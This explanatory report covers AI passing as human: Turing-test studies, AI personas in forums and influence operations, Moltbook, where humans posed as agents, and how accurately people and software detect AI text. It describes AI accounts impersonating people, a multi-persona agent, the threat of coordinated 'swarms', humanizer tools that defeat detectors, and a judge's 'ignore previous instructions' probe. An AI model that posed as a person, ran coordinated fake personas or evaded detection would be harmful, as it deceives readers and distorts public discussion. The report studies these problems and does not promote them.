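In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to pick out the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) ran this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each judge chatted with both on a split screen for five minutes, then chose which one was human. Judges who guessed would pick the model half the time, so if they pick it in 50% of games, they cannot tell it from a person.

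Some models received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games when it had the persona and 36% when it didn't. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 56% and 38%. Judges chose ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of games, slightly more often than GPT-4o without a persona. With the persona, Llama fooled 65% of the online judges but only 45% of the students, while both groups chose GPT-4.5 more often than the real people.

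A score of 73% means the judges would have done better by flipping a coin, so they must have noticed some difference between the two partners and misread it. Most judges relied on small talk, and their reasons were usually about style or how smoothly the conversation went. Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange or told a partner to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this. It is unclear whether these tricks helped or better judges happened to use them.

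Jones and Bergen chose the persona because it did best in a pilot with five prompts and seven models. The results therefore show how well a model can pass as a person when someone has looked for a convincing persona, which anyone running fake accounts also has good reason to do.

The five-minute conversations had a median of only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a 15-minute version with 205 new participants and a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which judges also picked as the human at least 50% of the time. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones concludes that people "should be much less confident" that a stranger online is human.

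### Why a chat is not a thread

In some ways, an AI can pass as a person more easily on a forum than in a Turing test. The judge in a Turing test knows that one of the two partners is a machine, can compare it directly with a person and can ask it anything. Forum readers have no such warning, and most of them read a comment once and never reply. The operator can also take as long as they like to choose the best of 16 drafts.

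It gets harder for an AI account to pass as a person the longer it posts on a forum, because its comments stay up under one name, where anyone can compare them. If each comment had an independent 1% chance of giving the account away, the chance of exposure after 100 comments would be 63%. The account's biography must also stay consistent, and the platform can see sign-up details and posting times, which judges in a Turing test cannot. This may be why 21 of the Zurich accounts were lost within two weeks even though the accounts satisfied their readers.

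A good Turing-test score is therefore decent evidence that a single exchange will pass as human, but poor evidence that an account will last for months.

### AI accounts in the wild

Digg, a site where users submit links and vote on them, reopened to the public in January 2026 and closed two months later. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote in *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026) that marketers who try to game search engines had spotted the site's value at launch, and that bots arrived within hours. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Digg* that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and brought in outside vendors, but could not keep up with automated posts, comments and votes. In a post on X quoted by the Daily Dot, the company also attributed the closure to a failure to find "the right product-market fit".

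Digg recognised tens of thousands of AI accounts, although its collapse is often blamed on AI that nobody could recognise. But it lost confidence in the remaining accounts, and above all in the votes. A bot can vote without writing anything, which leaves readers no prose to judge.

Some accounts pass as people even though they are labeled as AI in their profiles. In July 2025, the Instagram account of Mia Zelu, an AI-generated personality, posted pictures that seemed to show a young woman at the Wimbledon tennis championships. Some people commented as if she had been there, presumably because they had seen the pictures in their feed and never opened the profile, which described Zelu as an AI influencer.

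Political operators also use AI accounts, but with little success in the cases that have come to light. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 personas on X and Facebook. The service used the model to write posts and to choose when each persona should like, share or comment on other people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. An OpenAI threat report from June 2025 described an operation, probably based in China, that wrote both posts and the replies to them, to make it look as if people were interested. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused, but the user's later requests suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without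 it.

These reports come from companies describing misuse they caught on their own services. They would not include operators who run open-weight models on private machines, or those good enough to avoid notice. The reports show that people are trying this, and that the attempts the companies caught mostly failed to find an audience.

### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha, Baronchelli and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026) that better-organised accounts would succeed where these failed. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adjust to people's reactions and need little human supervision. Older bot networks were detectable because they posted the same text many times, whereas a swarm would study a community, join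 it and talk like its members.

According to the paper, a swarm of AI accounts could influence people even if no single message is very persuasive. People judge what is normal partly by how many others seem to believe it, and they give more weight to voices that look independent. A swarm could supply those voices and create what the paper calls synthetic consensus. The accounts could also test many versions of a message, keep whatever works, and fill the web with text that later AI models will learn from.

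There is good evidence that AI personas can pass as people in short exchanges, and some of the Zurich accounts lasted for months. An AI can also coordinate personas on a small scale, as the AISI agent did when it posed as both miraholt31 and Lena Brandt. That case also shows the scheme's weakness, since one suspicious student exposed it.

There is much less evidence for the step that matters most, which is whether many fake voices change people's opinions. The Zurich experiment doesn't provide any, because the 1,532 comments in the archive were spread over 1,515 threads. Hardly any thread contained two of them and no poster faced a false majority, so the experiment's delta rates measure how persuasive single arguments were.

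Other experiments suggest that posing as a person makes an AI little more persuasive in a single argument. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports a study in which 955 people described a conspiracy theory or other dubious idea they believed, then discussed it with GPT-4o for two rounds. Their belief weakened whether or not they recognised their partner as AI. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) summarises two large studies which found that chatbots persuade by presenting many factual claims, some of them made up, rather than by tailoring arguments to the individual. This fits the Zurich draft, in which information about the poster's age and politics made no clear difference.

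If AI accounts persuade mainly through facts, a chatbot that disclosed it was an AI could make many of the same arguments. Posing as a person also gets an account into forums that ban AI and lets it offer personal testimony, which is worthless once readers know that nobody lived through the events. It also lets one operator appear to be many people. The swarm argument depends on this last advantage, which these experiments did not test.

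Participants in the laboratory studies had also agreed to take part in a conversation. A swarm of AI accounts has to get people's attention first, which the operations that Anthropic and OpenAI caught mostly failed to do. Researchers could test how the number of AI accounts that agree in a thread affects readers, without repeating the Zurich team's mistakes, by recruiting volunteers to a purpose-built forum and varying that number. They would have to tell the volunteers that some accounts might be AI. This would make the volunteers warier than ordinary readers, so any effect found despite the warning would be hard to dismiss.

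## What happened when people posed as AI agents?

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. People could read it but were not allowed to post. Within days, screenshots of agents founding a religion and looking for ways to talk in private had spread across X, and Elon Musk wrote of "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. Some of those screenshots were fake, and people had written or prompted some of the real posts.

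### How an agent joined and posted

Most of the agents ran on the program OpenClaw, as did the Wikipedia agent TomWikiAssist. Huamani (2026) explains in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that owners set up an agent on their own computer, usually gave it a simple personality and then told it to join. The owner confirmed the link with a post on X, and the agent received a secret key that works like a password. OpenClaw then ran the agent at intervals. Each time, the agent read recent posts and either wrote something or did nothing.

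Agents posted through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Each request contained a key and the text of the post. Moltbook could check that the key was valid, but nothing in the request showed whether a model or a person had written the text. Anyone with a key could therefore type a post and send it as an agent. It was even easier to tell an agent what to write. The Daily Dot describes an X user who shared screenshots that showed them telling a bot to post its plan to "overthrow humanity".

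Reporters and security researchers soon posed as agents themselves. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* reports that a Wired reporter did so with help from ChatGPT. In Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, a researcher who also posed as an agent found mostly spam and scams. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly suspected that people had scripted some of the most viral posts, but said in The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* that this was "close to impossible to measure".

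### What the open database allowed

Schlicht, the entrepreneur who created Moltbook, said that AI had written all of its code. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, found that the site's public code contained a key to its database. Such keys are harmless if the database has rules about who may see which rows, but Moltbook had not set any. The key therefore gave access to everything in the database, including 1.5 million agents' keys, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages.

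A stranger with an agent's key could post as that agent, even if it was one of the most popular. Visitors could also rewrite existing posts without any agent's key, which Wiz confirmed by editing one. Moltbook fixed the last of the security flaws about three hours after Wiz first contacted it on 31 January. Even the name on a post from before then is weak evidence of which agent's account it came from.

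The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, a total that the site put at more than 1.6 million a few days later. That averages roughly 90 agents per owner, but Gal Nagli of Wiz told Huamani that his own agent had registered a million accounts. If the 1.5 million included those, the other owners averaged about 30 each. Most registered agents never posted. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". That fairly describes who owned the accounts, but it doesn't establish who wrote the posts.

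### Three viral stories and where they came from

Business Today (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review found that "a human pretending to be a bot" had written a post calling for private spaces where people could not observe the agents. The post included the line "Every time we coordinate, we perform for a public audience." Before this came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had shared screenshots of the post. He took it as a sign that agents were organising themselves, and called the site "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

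Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, looked into several viral posts and was more cautious. He told The Verge that people seemed to have written or at least directed some of them. Several posts about private communication also appeared to be advertising, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. A commercial link gives someone a motive to plant a post, but it doesn't show whether an agent's owner typed the post or prompted the agent to write it.

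In a second story, agents invented a language that people could not read. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, compares it with the alarm in 2017 over Facebook chatbots that had supposedly done the same. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* says that people staged the famous post behind the story. However, that does not explain the many other posts that discussed secret languages.

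The religion, Crustafarianism, has the least certain origin of the three. Platformer reported that one person's agent had created it and built a website for it. According to an analysis of posting times, described below, the first account to mention it posted irregularly, which suggests that a person was involved. The announcement included the joke "63 Prophet seats remain", which either a person or a language model told to be funny could have written.

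Other screenshots did not come from real posts. Platformer lists one that seemed to show an agent publishing its owner's credit card details, and another that showed a test that supposedly admitted only bots by requiring 10,000 clicks in under a second.

### Telling people from agents by their timing

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to separate human-directed from autonomous posting. Li analysed 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents from the site's first two weeks. The method relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat", the timer that wakes an agent. Moltbook's instructions set at least four hours between checks, so Li expected an agent left alone to post at fairly even intervals, and an owner's prompts to interrupt that pattern.

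Li measured how evenly each agent spaced its posts with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours average 4 hours and give a coefficient of about 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also average 4 hours but give a coefficient of 1.3. Li excluded comments, because agents may comment in immediate response to a mention, and included only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts.

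| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of classed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

These results come from the version dated 12 February. In the first version, dated five days earlier, Li classed 26.5% of agents as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. That version covered fewer days, and Li classed agents with as few as three posts. In it, irregular posters were also more likely to have throwaway owner accounts and promotional text, which supported the timing test. Both associations disappeared in the later version's larger dataset.

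That leaves the site's shutdown as the main check. Moltbook went offline after the security failure, and when it returned on 3 February, every agent's owner had to set up a new key. Li reasoned that people actively steering their agents would notice first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But the 36.9% comes from the paper's first version, and the current figure is 54.8%, so the difference is smaller than the paper reports. The paper also contradicts itself about who came back first. One passage says autonomous agents resumed before people re-engaged because they needed no manual setup, although the reset applied to every agent.

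### Does regular timing mean autonomy?

The shutdown may have created some of the irregularity that Li attributes to people. Suppose an agent posts ten times exactly four hours apart, goes silent for the 44 hours that Li says the outage lasted, and then posts ten more times on the same schedule. Its coefficient would be about 1.5, so it would count as human-influenced under Li's thresholds, even though nobody intervened except to replace its key. The start and end times in the paper are 68 hours apart, which would make the coefficient even higher. Li describes removing only gaps under one second, not the gap left by the outage.

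If the calculation included the outage, that also undermines the restart test. Any agent that posted before the shutdown and again soon after it has one very long gap in its record, so many of the first agents to return would look irregular whether or not a person was prompting them.

An agent's posting can also become irregular if it skips turns. The heartbeat only wakes the agent, and the model then decides whether to post. If it posts at random on half of its checks, the coefficient is √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.7, which is in the unclear range. Such an agent must post on more than three-quarters of its checks to count as autonomous.

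A person's posts can also look autonomous if they write them and have a script send one every four hours. Li acknowledges this but thinks it would take too much effort to be common, although scheduling a batch of advertisements takes very little effort. The agents classed as autonomous also posted a median of 11.3 times a day, while a four-hour timer allows only six checks. Some owners may have set shorter timers, but a simple posting script would also produce this pattern.

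Comments on the same site show that people can easily produce regular timing. Four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments in the first version's data, nearly all on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li interprets this precision as evidence that a person was running a script. That is reasonable, but regular timing alone cannot be a sign of human control in comments and a sign of no human control in posts.

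Timing is therefore a rough clue to when somebody intervened. It can't show who chose the topic or wrote the words, and Li had no posts of known origin to measure the method's error rate. The 54.8% is better read as the share of frequent posters with uneven timing than as the share under human direction.

### Viral themes and fading influence

Li then searched for the earliest post on each of six viral themes and checked the timing of its author's posts. None of these authors was in the autonomous group, but only four had posted enough to be classed. Since 15.3% of classed agents were autonomous, four picked at random would have about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) of including no autonomous agents, so the finding isn't decisive.

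The second piece of evidence is that the themes became less common after the restart. Hostility to humans fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, and talk of consciousness from 10.2% to 4.0%. Li concludes that people had been sustaining these themes. But the phrase "my human", which Moltbook's instructions to agents suggested, fell almost fourfold, more than consciousness or Crustafarianism did. The declines could also reflect novelty wearing off for everyone, or the departure of many early agents, including three-quarters of those Li first classed as autonomous.

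The last part of the analysis asks how long a person's influence survives once agents start replying to one another. Li used 267 threads in which at least one comment had received a reply, and compared the average length of the text at each level:

| Who started the thread | Original post | Comment | Reply to a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-influenced agent | 119 words | 65 words | 16 words |
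| Autonomous agent | 67 words | 68 words | 38 words |

Li fitted exponential decay curves to these averages. In such curves, the gap between a text's characteristics and a floor shrinks by the same proportion at each level. The half-life, or the number of levels over which the gap halves, was 0.58 for human-influenced threads and 0.72 for autonomous ones. Li infers that human influence fades quickly and that agents' conversations soon converge on a common style.

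The word counts fit such a curve poorly. With a half-life of 0.58, each drop should be about 30% of the one before. The first drop in the human-influenced threads is 54 words, so the second should be about 16, but it is 49. In the autonomous threads, the word count does not drop at the first step. Length is also a weak measure of influence, because forum replies tend to be shorter than the posts that start threads, and a reply of any length can fully adopt or ignore a person's idea. To test whether ideas fade, a researcher could plant a known claim and follow it down the thread.

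### Puppets or agents?

Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) endorses a passage from MIT Technology Review which argues that even the posts bots wrote on Moltbook were "more puppetry than autonomy". The passage quotes Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that builds agents for businesses, who says that people are involved from setup to publishing and that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". Owners did choose to connect their agents, and they picked the agents' personalities and gave them standing instructions. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told Huamani that an agent told to post on Moltbook will produce something like a Reddit comment full of science-fiction clichés, because its training data contained plenty of both.

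On the other reading, much real agent behaviour remains after the human posts are removed. Platformer points to the volume of posts and to the blogger Scott Alexander, who connected his own agent and found that its posts resembled the others. Claude models, which ran many of the agents, were already known to drift towards consciousness and existence when they talk to one another, so people need not have written the posts about consciousness. In one early count of 93 apparently power-seeking posts, which were among those that seemed most alarming, 54 were attributed to people, and agents had probably written the other 39.

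Alexander also describes individual agents in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*. One, AI-Noon, reminded its owner of Islamic prayer times and commented on current issues in the manner of a Muslim jurist. Another agent, Eudaemon, began to use *ikhlas*, an Islamic idea of sincerity, in its posts about whether agents mean what they say. Alexander knew of no other AI that had done this. It is a good example of one agent's output changing another's, though Eudaemon's owner could have suggested the idea.

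The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Greyling mostly describes who set the agents up and Alexander mostly describes what the agents did afterwards. Greyling goes too far if "explicit human direction" means that a person ordered each post. When an agent starts running at night and answers a stranger, its human owner has not chosen the reply. But a reply that nobody ordered is not evidence that the agent has plans of its own. The text on Moltbook was probably largely machine-written, but the posts that made the site famous were among the least reliable examples of machine writing.

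### Later studies and the sale to Meta

Some researchers accepted the site's description of itself. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that Moltbook has "no human users in the interaction loop", which the demonstrations by reporters and Wiz contradict. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, also describe the site as populated only by agents. Their revised analysis from October covers over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. As on human forums, a few accounts and posts attracted most of the activity, and attention to a post faded with time. One difference was that upvotes grew more slowly than the number of comments. These patterns describe the site as a whole, whoever wrote the posts, so they don't depend on the agents being autonomous or show that they were.

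*The Moltbook Files*, a dataset paper from May 2026 that surveys this research, reports findings more relevant to the dispute. Agents drifted from their assigned roles towards the general behaviour in their training data, and towards the kinds of content that earned upvotes. This drift is hard to explain if owners dictated every post, although owners who wanted upvotes could have caused the shift towards upvoted content.

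In February, Moltbook introduced a puzzle to keep people out, the reverse of those that websites use to block bots. Anyone posting had to solve a lobster-themed maths problem in scrambled text, faster than a person could manage. But a person can have a script send the puzzle to a language model and then post whatever they like, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model wrote the post.

Meta agreed to buy the site on 10 March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026), and brought the founders into its AI division. In a statement quoted by The Next Web, the company praised Moltbook's "always-on directory" for connecting agents and did not mention the posts. By June, the site listed about 2.9 million registered agents and described about 207,000 of them, or 7%, as human-verified. Verification links an agent to an owner, which helps establish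 who is responsible for the agent but not who writes its posts.

### Human work sold as AI

People had financial reasons to pose as AI agents on Moltbook. A cryptocurrency called MOLT, launched alongside the site, rose by more than 1,800% in a day, and a viral post could advertise an app. Showmen and companies have also passed off human work as a machine's to make money. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, audiences paid to watch the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a human player hidden in its cabinet.

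Recent cases are often partly automated, which makes them harder to judge. In 2015, Facebook began testing M, an assistant in its Messenger app. When the software could not handle a request, a person took over, and the user could not tell. People answered more than 70% of requests. Facebook had said publicly that people trained and supervised M, so users could have known that staff were involved, but not that staff answered most requests.

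In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any website with one tap. According to the indictment, Saniger raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero. Hundreds of contractors, many at a call centre in the Philippines, were entering the orders by hand. Shoppers got their goods either way, but the difference mattered to investors because a business that needs a worker for every order is worth far less than one whose software can handle a million more orders at little extra cost.

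## Can readers or software tell AI text from human text?

Ordinary readers do little better than chance at telling AI text from human text. Some people who often write with AI do far better, and the best detection software makes few mistakes on a page of prose. Most forum comments are much shorter than a page, which makes them harder to classify.

### Ordinary and practised readers

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether AI had written a self-description and were right 50–52% of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. University lecturers did slightly better in a study included in the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), where 63 of them recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones.

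Short posts give similar results. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, asked 250 people to sort tweets into human and AI-written. Participants were right 54% of the time when the AI tweets came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on 2,000 real tweets. This training removed most of the quirks of GPT-4o's ordinary tweets, such as too many emojis, and cost at most $26 for any model the researchers tried.

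*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) also concludes that readers cannot recognise AI-written news, based on 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people. But about 98% of the texts came from AI. If the judgements were spread evenly across the texts, only about 46 concerned human writing, too few to show much.

Readers who often use AI for writing are much better at recognizing AI text than readers who never do. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine native English speakers to judge whether non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by a person or by AI. Each batch contained 30 articles from American newspapers and magazines and 30 that a model had written to the same titles. Four of the readers never used AI for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles in the first batch but also flagged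 52% of the human ones, and they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five regularly used AI for work such as editing and copywriting. On average they caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 4% of the human ones.

Those five then judged four more batches, some of which used newer models or AI text reworded to avoid recognition. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles, an AI article they took for human. Individually they were less reliable. In the last batch, where the model had instructions to avoid the clues the readers had listed, one reader caught none of the AI articles and another wrongly flagged 23% of the human ones.

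Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader among their first five and then recruited four more with similar experience. The study therefore shows how accurately practised readers can identify AI text, but not how common such readers are on a forum. The readers also had whole articles to examine.

The practised readers mentioned vocabulary, including words that models overuse such as "crucial" and "testament", in 53% of their explanations. Sentence structure, such as constant lists of three, came next at 36%. They also noticed flawless grammar, a lack of surprises, and quotations in which every speaker sounded the same. The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than machines, when people make more.

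### How detectors work

Older detectors measure how predictable a text is. Since a language model gives a probability for every possible next token, software can run a finished comment through a model and record how probable each token was. The usual summary is called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N))

N is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability the model gave the first one. If every token has a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. AI text usually has low perplexity because models mostly pick likely tokens, so the detector flags texts whose perplexity is below some cut-off. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies through the text.

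But people write predictable sentences too, which is why Goedecke (2026) argues in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that a person is far more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce a watermark.

Most newer detectors are trained classifiers. Developers collect human texts, have models write counterparts on similar topics and of similar length, and train a neural network to give the AI texts higher scores. The network learns whatever separates the two sets, including patterns nobody could list. Developers can then find human texts it wrongly flags as AI and train it further on those. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness.

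Both kinds of detector produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a text counts as AI-written. A higher cut-off produces fewer false accusations but misses more AI text.

### How accurate they are

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages from each of four models: GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of human texts wrongly flagged as AI, and the second is the highest share of AI texts missed for any one model.

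| Genre | Average human length | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.5% / 0.5% | 2.4% / 5.0% | 1.7% / 1.6% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 words | 0.8% / 2.0% | 1.0% / 7.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% |
| Blogs | 199 words | 0% / 1.0% | 0.5% / 4.5% | 0% / 2.1% |
| News | 460 words | 0.1% / 0.3% | 1.0% / 1.7% | 0.3% / 1.0% |
| Résumés | 790 words | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% |
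| Novels | 967 words | 0% / 0% | 0.5% / 3.2% | 0.3% / 0.6% |

These figures are close to best-case, because Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-off for each detector and genre using the same texts they tested. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages but only 3% of Gemini's. A free, older classifier based on the language model RoBERTa was nearly useless, wrongly flagging 31% to 78% of human texts depending on the genre.

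Error rates were higher for texts under 50 words, the length of many forum comments. Pangram wrongly flagged about 2% of human-written Amazon reviews this short as AI, and 2.5% of restaurant reviews. GPTZero wrongly flagged about 3% of each and missed up to 20% of the AI reviews. Originality.ai returned no score for some of these texts.

Later tests of longer texts confirm that the leading products rarely flag human writing. *Pangram is good* (Wheeler, April 2026) found one false positive in 800 human texts. Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages of about 500 words. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of them, although their true false positive rates could still be as high as about 0.6%. Originality.ai flagged 4%, mostly fiction. An Authors Guild test of human writing found larger differences between products, with some detectors making no errors and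 others wrong about every text (The Decoder, *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*).

Detectors miss more AI text when users try harder to hide the AI's role. The three detectors in Epoch AI's test missed at most 1% of passages when the models were given a simple prompt. They missed 10–18% when the models were given five passages by a real author and told to imitate the style. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated an author.

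"Humanizers" are rewriting tools sold to help AI text get past detectors. After Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through one called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran abstracts of academic papers through a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, and both Pangram and GPTZero then missed at least 96% of the AI versions. So a detector that works against one humanizer may fail against another. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their meaning, which matters more to a scientist than to someone posting fake reviews.

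The same experiment shows how detectors treat people who use AI only for polishing. Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After Gemini 3 Flash polished their prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For polished abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. The instructions allowed more than grammar correction, so the detectors were not wrong to find traces of AI editing, but their scores do not show whether the ideas came from a person.

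### Asking a chatbot

The newest general-purpose chatbots detect AI text as well as specialised products do, though earlier ones were poor at it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a document and a simple prompt, with no web access or examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the specialised detector Pangram each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram, but the result hardly favours the company, since chatbots can be much cheaper to use. The documents averaged 751 words, so these error rates may not hold for comments.

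Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could tell if a text's ideas came from a person or an AI. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 was right 97% of the time, averaged over the four combinations of human or AI ideas with human or AI prose. If that holds up, software could help with the polishing problem by distinguishing a person's argument in AI wording from an argument the AI invented. The hardest case was a person retelling AI ideas in their own words, which the study tested only with stories. Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI's in 98% of those texts, but the other leading models did so in only 30–80%.

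### What a flag means when AI text is rare

A detector's error rates do not by themselves tell a moderator how likely a flagged comment is to be AI-written. That also depends on how much AI text the forum contains. Take 10,000 comments and a detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text:

| AI share of comments | AI comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Share of flags that are right |
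|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |

Both rows use the same detector. But the second forum has 99 human comments for every AI comment, so even a small error rate produces more wrong flags than right ones. A moderator who banned everyone flagged there would ban mostly innocent people.

Better detectors help a great deal. If a detector wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 human comments, it would make about one wrong flag in the second forum, alongside 90 correct ones. At 2%, roughly Pangram's rate on the shortest Amazon reviews, it would make 198 wrong flags. A practised reader would make even more. At the rates from Russell and colleagues' first batch, one reader would find 93 of the forum's AI comments and wrongly flag 396 human ones.

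The same imperfect detector can still be used to estimate the total amount of AI text, without knowing which flags were wrong. Researchers do this with large collections of text by correcting for the detector's known error rates. For the second forum, correcting the 189 flags this way gives the true share of 1%.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

Detectors wrongly flag people with certain writing styles more often, although the calculation treats every human comment as equally likely to be flagged. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test, and on essays by American eighth-grade pupils. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays but almost none of the pupils' essays, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The cause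 appeared to be perplexity, because writers with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words. The detectors flagged fewer TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary sound more native, and more of the pupils' essays after it simplified their vocabulary.

That result no longer holds for all detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced most of them. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Four methods based on simple word probabilities flagged nearly everything, while Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two models, flagged almost nothing. Fast-DetectGPT, the detector behind the older Reddit estimates, flagged 25%. After professional editors corrected the manuscripts without changing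 their content, it flagged 32%.

The bias also depends on the text's language and length. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable than those by native speakers, the opposite of the English pattern. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the plagiarism-detection company Turnitin reported that its detector showed significant bias against non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Most forum comments are shorter than that. The same paper mentions concern that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI output, but calls the existing evidence anecdotal.

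With the best current detectors, non-native writers are probably at less risk of being flagged for prose they wrote unaided than for permitted AI help. They have more reason than native writers to have AI polish their English, and Karr and colleagues' results suggest that detectors will often flag the polished text.

Evidence of how a text was written can settle an accusation that AI wrote it. In May 2026, the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir was publicly accused of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove", a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Granta, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude about it. *The serpent in the code* (Global Voices, 2026) reports that Claude called the story "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". The prize's organisers examined the winners' drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. In the Commonwealth Foundation's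 *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026), they said they were satisfied that none of the winners had used AI to write their stories. Nazir later won the overall prize.

Desai and colleagues say Granta was "just a few months early", because newer models are much more accurate. That may be true of the average text, but a low average error rate would not have helped Nazir if his story was one of the exceptions, whereas his drafts did help him.

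In the other case, Adelphi University in New York accused a student, Orion Newby, of using AI for an essay and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Newsday reports that, according to his lawsuit, the university relied partly on detection software. In January 2026 a court annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record. According to a law firm's summary, LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student*, the university's actions lacked a rational basis and it had not properly followed its own procedures. The official who made the first decision had also handled the appeal. Forum users rarely get even a limited hearing like this, and few keep drafts of their comments.

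### What an account gives away

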